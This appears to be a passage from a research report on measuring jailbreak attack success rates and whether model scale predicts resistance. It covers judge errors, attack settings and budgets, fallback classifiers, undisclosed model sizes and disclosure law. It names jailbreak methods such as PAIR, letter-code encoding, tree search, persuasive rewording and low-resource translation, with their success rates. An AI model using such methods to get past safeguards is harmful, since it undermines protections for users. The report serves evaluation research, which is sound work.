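If t is the true success rate, the ASR that a judge reports is on average

h × t + f × (1 − t)

where h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers jailbreak equally often, with t at 50%. The judge is right about 80% of replies from each, but it reports ASRs of 60% and 46%. This happens if h is 90% and f is 30% for one system, while h is 76% and f is 16% for the other. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

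Errors that vary with model size can create a trend or hide one, as these invented figures show:

| Model | True rate (t) | Successes recognised (h) | Failures miscounted (f) | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False trend: small | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41% |
| False trend: large | 30% | 90% | 2% | 28% |
| Hidden trend: small | 40% | 70% | 5% | 31% |
| Hidden trend: large | 30% | 95% | 5% | 32% |

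Some evidence suggests that the judge's errors vary with model size. In Pal's study, a person rechecked about 80 replies per model. The person's agreement with the judge fell as the attack success rate under jailbreaks rose, with a correlation of −0.96 across twelve models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91 for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 0.71 for the smallest. If the judge and the person counted similar numbers of successes, they disagreed on about one reply from the largest model and 11 from the smallest.

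Kappa does not show whether the judge counted too many successes or too few, but this much error could not explain Pal's whole trend. Even if all 11 disputed replies were false successes and all came from the roughly 40 rechecked replies to jailbreaks, the smallest model's ASR would fall from 70.8% to about 43%, still far above the largest model's 12.6%. The same correction might eliminate a trend of 10 or 20 points.

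Automated judges do much worse on difficult replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four widely used judges matched human labels only slightly more often than chance on 6,642 replies from four open models. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. However, the sample contained only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most obvious refusals, so the judges would have been right more often across all replies.

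#### More attempts, more false successes

Judge errors add up when a test makes several attempts at each request and counts the request as jailbroken if any one succeeds. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, a model that never complies would have a measured attack success rate (ASR) of about 63% after 100 independent attempts per request (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many replies had the highest ASR before correction for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

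In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were found at least one success for 50% of requests, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Some of the first judge's extra successes were incoherent text.

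The same two judges disagreed even more about an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Across three models, its ASR was 96.0% when judged by the phrase search and 2.7% when judged by the language model. Many of one model's replies only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

### Attack settings

Two studies can also run the same attack with different settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried many settings of two attacks on the same 100 requests. The attacks were PAIR and one that teaches the target model a letter code, then sends the request in that code. The last column of the table shows the share of requests for which at least one setting jailbroke the model.

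| Attack | Model | Best setting | Average setting | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (9 settings) | Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| PAIR (9 settings) | Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Letter code (36 settings) | Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Letter code (36 settings) | Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Letter code (36 settings) | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

A paper could truthfully report an attack success rate of 81%, 16% or 100% for the letter code on Mistral 7B. The choice of attack also changes which model looks safer. The small Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than Mistral with PAIR but harder with the letter code, perhaps because it was worse at using the code. The models come from different developers, so differences other than size could explain these results, but someone who ran only one of the attacks could draw the wrong conclusion about the effect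 of size.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on one model by changing the attacks' budgets. An attack that rewrites prompts had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 replies per request, while one that uses a fictional scenario had a rate of 32% with one reply. When both were allowed up to five replies, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional scenario's rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five parallel searches to one, so the change in replies may not be the only cause of its drop.

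### Prompts that a model does not answer

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests to compare Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. The table gives results for a tree-search attack, in which a language model explores many versions of a prompt, and for an attack that uses a single persuasive rewording. The "answered" columns leave out attempts that produced an empty reply.

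| Model | Tree search, all attempts | Tree search, answered | Persuasion, all attempts | Persuasion, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Fable 5 has a much lower attack success rate than Opus 4.8 across all attempts, but the two rates are almost equal among answered prompts. That 0.4-point difference could be due to chance. The figures imply that Opus 4.8 answered about 84% of the tree-search prompts and Fable 5 only about 52%, which accounts for nearly all of the gap across all attempts. Under persuasion, Fable 5 is far more resistant by both measures.

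The headline rate is better for estimating how often a system produces harmful text, because an empty reply contains none. The rate among answered prompts may be closer to the model's own resistance if a separate filter caused the empty replies. But this rate compares the models on different prompts, and Fable 5 may have left the most obviously harmful ones unanswered. Comparing only the prompts that both models answered would be fairer.

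The models' ranking also depends on how many judges must agree. On the two attacks combined, Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.1 when two votes were enough (9.9% against 9.8%), but clearly harder when four were required (5.8% against 8.2%). Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised Fable 5.1's rates.

### What a study has to hold fixed

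Before its ASRs can test any measure of scale, a study needs to keep at least the following the same for every model:

- The harmful requests. Complying with them should clearly break the policy that the study is testing.
- The attack, its settings and the attacking model. If researchers refine the attack against each target, they should use the same search procedure and limits.
- The number of attempts and the rule for stopping. Researchers should also report how many attempts each model actually faced.
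- The judge and its threshold for success. People should check a sample of replies from each model, because one judge can have different error rates on different models.
- The treatment of empty and incoherent replies, with their share reported separately.
- The way the models run, including the randomness of their replies, numerical precision, system prompt and any filters. For hosted models, Pal recommends using a fixed provider and repeating each test at least three times.

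The attack also has to produce success rates well away from 0% and 100% on most models. Researchers can check this in a small trial and choose a stronger or weaker attack before testing all the models.

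## How undisclosed model details affect comparisons between developers

Even with a perfectly fair attack test, researchers need a measure of each model's scale to relate the results to scale, and the developers of the most capable models no longer publish one. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

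### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of the fall reflects stricter questions. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

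The table shows the three categories that matter most for predicting jailbreak resistance. Model information has four questions, including one on basic properties such as size and architecture. Compute has nine questions. Mitigations has five, including ones on which protections the developer added after pretraining and how well they work.

| Developer | Flagship model in mid-2025 | Model information | Compute | Mitigations |
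|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 (open) | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 75% | 44% | 20% |
| Meta | Llama 4 (open) | 75% | 22% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (open) | 75% | 11% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 80% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 0% | 11% | 60% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 11% | 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
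| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Some developers publish the size of their models and others describe their safeguards in detail, but only IBM does both. Anthropic's only point for model information was for stating which other models Claude depends on. To separate the effect of size from the effect of safeguards, a researcher needs information about both for the same model.

A model's training compute can sometimes be calculated even when its developer has a low compute score. Only IBM and the business software company Writer gave a compute figure for their final training run, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate it. None of the closed developers in the table disclosed how much training data it used.

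Developers also disclose little about the scale of their newest models. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes types of data and the use of reinforcement learning but gives no parameter count or compute figure. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" but does not quantify it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the same models' parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Both developers write much more about safeguards. Anthropic lists the subjects that trigger Fable 5's classifiers, and OpenAI describes new training against jailbreaks, which it tested partly with an attacking model not used in that training.

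### How researchers work around the gaps

The simplest solution is to leave closed models out of the analysis of size, as Pal's *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* does with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under jailbreaks, Pro had the lowest attack success rate of all twelve models, at 9.4%, and Flash had 13.4%.

The omission matters because the strength of the trend depends on how large Flash and Pro are. Across the other ten models, the correlation between the logarithm of total parameters and the ASR is −0.87. If Flash had 100 billion parameters and Pro had 1 trillion, including them would strengthen the correlation slightly, to −0.89, and size would account for 79% of the variation in ASR (R²). If they had only 5 billion and 20 billion, the correlation would weaken to −0.75, and size would account for 57%. These sizes are hypothetical, but nothing Google has published rules out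 either pair.

Young avoided the problem by choosing models with published sizes. As a result, the study's only OpenAI models are the two open-weight GPT-OSS models, its only Google model is Gemma 3 12B, and it includes no Anthropic models. Young describes the targets as frontier models from eight vendors, but the findings about OpenAI and Google do not cover the systems most of their customers use.

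Another approach replaces size with something outsiders can measure. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), the later version of their study of attacker and target capability, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues use a benchmark score to represent a target's ability to defend itself, because compute spent on safety training is not public. To reduce differences in safety training, they gave every target the same system prompt and fitted a separate trend for each model family. The trend for Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family came close to the ASRs of closed models from OpenAI and Google. This suggests that researchers can sometimes forecast ASR without knowing a model's size, although such a forecast cannot show whether size explains the result.

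The UK AI Security Institute may know details that developers do not publish, but it doesn't name the systems when it compares how long experts needed to jailbreak them. Readers therefore can't look up even the rough public facts about each system, such as its price or benchmark scores.

### Models with known sizes are a biased sample

Most models with published sizes have open weights, so they often run without the filters and monitors that usually protect closed models. Models of known size therefore include many that rely on trained refusal alone and few of the best-defended systems.

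A trend among open models may not apply to closed ones, because a filter can stop a jailbreak that the main model would have answered. Leaving out the most resistant systems also narrows the range of attack success rates, which can hide a relationship that exists across all models.

Adding closed systems with guessed sizes would confound size with safeguards, because many of these systems are probably both large and better defended. To avoid this, researchers would have to compare models with their outer safeguards off, and usually only the developer can arrange that. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its GPT-6 Astra card on the main model without its production classifiers. An outside tester who attacks Astra through OpenAI's ordinary service tests the whole system, so the results aren't comparable with OpenAI's figures.

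### Estimating size and compute from outside

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models that includes estimates of training compute. It uses several estimation methods, depending on what is known about each model.

The most reliable is the formula used throughout the preceding sections, 6 × active parameters × training tokens. When the developer does not publish those counts, hardware can sometimes replace them:

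training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, often between 30% and 50%. DeepSeek-V3's training compute can be estimated from both chip time and the parameter formula, so the two methods can be compared. Training took 2,788,000 GPU hours, or about 10 billion GPU seconds, on chips with a peak of roughly 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that gives 3.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the parameter formula's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, for which the same chips have twice the peak speed. Using the higher peak with the same utilisation gives 6 to 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Without details of the training run, it is hard to know which calculation to trust.

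For many closed models, even the number of chips is uncertain. In those cases, Epoch can estimate compute by comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates are useful for tracking the industry but poor for testing whether compute predicts jailbreak resistance. Because they are derived from benchmark scores, any correlation with resistance would mostly reflect the correlation between capability and resistance.

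Parameter counts are even harder to estimate. Models that use more parameters per token tend to be slower and more expensive to run, so analysts can estimate the count from speed and price. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, used this reasoning in 2024 to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, and warned that the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Prices and speeds also change for reasons unrelated to size. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 in a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly and costs twice as much, $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. Both modes use the same model, although the fast mode's higher price would suggest a larger model and its speed a smaller one. Developers can also discount a model, reserve more chips for it or run it at lower precision.

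### What errors in size do to a correlation

Epoch labels its estimates by confidence. It expects its "confident" figures to be within a factor of about 3 of the truth, its "likely" figures within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30, each with 90% probability.

Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation. If they are unrelated to both true size and resistance, then

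observed correlation = true correlation × √q

where q is the share of the variance in the estimated sizes that reflects real differences between models. The variance is calculated on the logarithm of size. If half of it is noise, q is 0.5, and a true correlation of −0.6 appears as −0.6 × 0.71 ≈ −0.42. R² falls from 0.36 to 0.18, so size would seem to account for only half as much of the variation in ASR as it really does.

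The amount of noise Epoch's intervals add depends on how much the models differ in compute. The table assumes that the standard deviation of true compute is a factor of 4, so about two thirds of the models are within a factor of 4 of the geometric mean.

| Error in the estimates (90% interval) | Share of variance that is real (q) | A true correlation of −0.6 appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 81% | −0.54 |
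| Within a factor of 10 | 49% | −0.42 |
| Within a factor of 30 | 31% | −0.33 |

The weaker correlation is also harder to detect. A study with about 20 models would have an 80% chance of finding a correlation of −0.6 at the usual significance level. To have the same chance of finding a correlation of −0.42, it would need about 40 models, more than most studies in this field have tested. A study that used "likely" estimates for 20 models could easily report no effect of compute when there was a fairly strong one. Errors in the ASR itself would weaken the correlation further.

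#### Errors that differ by developer

Random error in size estimates makes a real trend look weaker, while errors that differ between developers can create a trend where none exists. In an invented example, developers A and B each have three models, A's true sizes match B's, and size has no effect on the attack success rate (ASR). A's systems are better defended, so their ASR is lower. An analyst overestimates A's sizes fourfold because A charges more, and larger models then appear more resistant to jailbreaks.

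| Developer | True sizes (billions of parameters) | Estimated sizes (billions) | ASR of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 200, 400 | 400, 800, 1,600 | 20% |
| B | 100, 200, 400 | 100, 200, 400 | 50% |

The true correlation between the logarithm of model size and the attack success rate is zero. With the estimated sizes it is −0.77, so size appears to account for 60% of the variation.

Safeguards could bias estimates of model size that are based on price. OpenAI uses a separate monitoring system to check all of Astra's tool-using work outside the company, and says this uses significant compute. If a developer raised prices to cover that compute, an analyst who estimated size from price would tend to overestimate the size of well-monitored systems. Those systems might also be the hardest to jailbreak, which would make size appear to improve resistance even if it didn't. A larger sample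 would not correct this error, because the overestimates would not average out.

If the size estimates for one developer's models are all off by the same factor, comparing those models only with each other removes the error. In the example, the correlation among developer A's models is zero with either true or estimated sizes. But the errors might also vary within a developer, for instance if it put stronger safeguards on its most expensive model.

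### What else is hidden behind the interface

Even if Anthropic published the parameter count of Claude Fable 5.1, it would be unclear how to use the figure, because another model often answers requests sent to Fable 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a commentary on the Fable 5.1 system card, collects figures from a Gray Swan test in which an automated attacker targeted coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5, so a comparison of the two Fable models' attack success rates in that test would mostly compare Opus 4.8 with itself.

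When a classifier sends a share w of the requests to a fallback model,

system ASR = w × fallback's ASR + (1 − w) × main model's ASR

where each ASR is measured on the requests that the model in question answered. If attacks succeeded 20% of the time against the fallback and 2% against the main model, and w were 95%, the system's ASR would be 19.1%. A chart that placed this result at the main model's size would make a resistant model look vulnerable.

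In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers one of Fable 5's new classifiers goes to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. The API has no automatic fallback by default. The same jailbreak could therefore get an answer from Opus in the app and no answer through the API, although both products are called Fable 5.

Benchmark scores have the same problem when researchers use them in place of size. paddo reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the difference to its cyber safeguards, which activated on some tasks. An analyst who used the scores to compare the underlying models would conclude that Mythos was more capable, even though the two have the same parameters.

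OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk. Sending thousands of jailbreak attempts from one account might well trigger such a flag, which would make Astra more likely to refuse later attempts than the first ones. OpenAI does not give outsiders a way to tell from the replies whether this has happened.

#### Updates

A product's name can stay the same while its defences change. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the model's system card because it had changed how one of the safeguards behaved. Weeks later it added the classifier that Poireault describes, which targets a known jailbreak. Some users then thought the model itself had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group had to rerun its tests to show that the parameters were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

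Anthropic documented the first of these changes, but many developers give customers no reliable way to tell versions apart. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring model versions. OpenAI warns that the Astra card's scores for older models may come from later versions than those it first released. Google had retired every Gemini 1.5 model by September 2025, so nobody outside the company can now repeat earlier tests on them.

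#### Gateways

Researchers often reach hosted models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to one of several companies running the model. Pal used a gateway called OpenRouter for the larger open models. By default, it routes requests based on availability, price and performance, so two runs of the same test may go to different companies, with different filters or settings. Pal cites earlier research in which a DeepSeek model moderated sensitive topics differently when run on the researchers' own computers than when hosted by DeepSeek. Even when an open model's exact parameter count is known, its test results may therefore partly reflect the host's filters or settings.

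### Why developers keep the figures secret

Competition is the most obvious reason developers withhold model details. A rival that knew a model's size, training compute and token count could work out much of how it was trained without paying for the same experiments. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in computing infrastructure see it as an advantage and hide the details to protect it. They also point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their training data, and to the risk that publishing evidence of harm could lead to more lawsuits. Some companies that declined to take part in the Index gave other reasons, such as being too busy to prepare a report.

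The main argument that developers could disclose more is that companies in similar positions make very different choices. For every large group of questions about how a model was built, at least one company scored zero while another scored 90% or more. IBM and Writer disclose their training compute and still compete for business customers. This shows disclosure is possible, but it is weaker evidence about the leading developers, which probably have more to lose because more rivals want to copy them. Copyright is also a poor reason to withhold a parameter count, because the count doesn't reveal which books or websites the developer used.

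Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. An attacker who knew exactly how a classifier worked could look for inputs that it misses. It is much less clear how a parameter count would help someone write a jailbreak, especially since attackers already succeed without it. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security when withholding other information, yet disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that question. A developer could similarly publish which types of safeguard were active in a test without explaining how to get around them.

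A broader safety argument is that publishing training details would help others build dangerous models faster. OpenAI took this concern seriously in its GPT-4 report, which proposed sharing further details with selected third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Similar private sharing could give jailbreak researchers most of what they need.

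### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the necessary information. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the compute used in training. These duties have applied to newly released models since August 2025. Different groups see different parts:

- The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and national authorities can request the full documentation, and must protect trade secrets in it.
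- Companies that build the model into their own products receive a smaller set of information, including the architecture and number of parameters. A form in the EU's voluntary code of practice lets developers give these companies the parameter count as a range.
- The public gets a summary of the training content, with no requirement to state the model's size or compute.

The Act exempts many open-weight models from the first two requirements, but their sizes are usually public. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Documentation for models classed as posing systemic risk must also describe adversarial testing and changes such as alignment and fine-tuning.

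In principle, the AI Office could therefore make a comparison that outside researchers cannot. It can demand the documentation and evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act allows these evaluations only for checking compliance or investigating systemic risks, so a general study of size and jailbreaks would need to serve one of those purposes. The documentation also has no standard unit for safety training, and the Office might have to work out active parameters from the description of the architecture.

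California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish reports when they release such models. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require parameter counts or exact compute figures, so readers learn at most that a covered model is above the threshold.

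Partnership on AI argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly make disclosure private, and that private disclosure cannot create the trust that public information does. Private disclosure would at least let those with access measure how model size affects jailbreak resistance, but other researchers could not check the result or use the same data to test a different explanation.

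### Disclosures that would allow a comparison

A test across developers would need the following for each system:

- Total and active parameters and training compute for the main model and for any model that can answer in its place.
- A record of which model produced each reply, and whether a classifier intervened.
- Figures for safety training, such as compute, number of examples and hours of expert testing, all counted in the same way.
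- A list of the safeguards that were active, and results with the outer ones switched off as well as on.
- A version number that changes whenever the model, its system prompt or its safeguards change, and access to that version until the tests are finished.

Analysts could compare models without knowing their exact sizes. If developers reported compute in tenfold bands, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and analysts used the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, a true correlation of −0.6 would appear as about −0.54, under the same assumptions as in the table of Epoch's intervals. That is about as accurate as using Epoch's most confident estimates. Bands based on the developers' own records would also avoid errors that vary with price or safeguards. However, the bands would need to separate the largest models by size. The EU form's top band includes all models with at least 1 trillion parameters,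 so two models in it could differ in size by a factor of five or more.

Researchers could compare models from the same developer if they knew only the ratios between the models' sizes. OpenAI, for example, could state how many times larger GPT-6 Astra is than the cheaper GPT-6 Sol without revealing the size of either. Researchers could then check whether the attack success rate fell as size rose within each developer's range, and combine the results from several developers. This would control for differences that affect all of one developer's models equally, but researchers would still need to know about any differences in safety training between the models.

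Developers could give their most sensitive figures only to an evaluator such as the AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluator would run the same attacks on every system and publish the estimated effect of size, its margin of error and the method, without naming the models. Because there are only a handful of developers, someone who recognised a model's attack success rate might be able to work out its size even from an anonymous chart. The evaluator would therefore probably have to publish only the summary figures and let a second body with access to the same data check the calculation.
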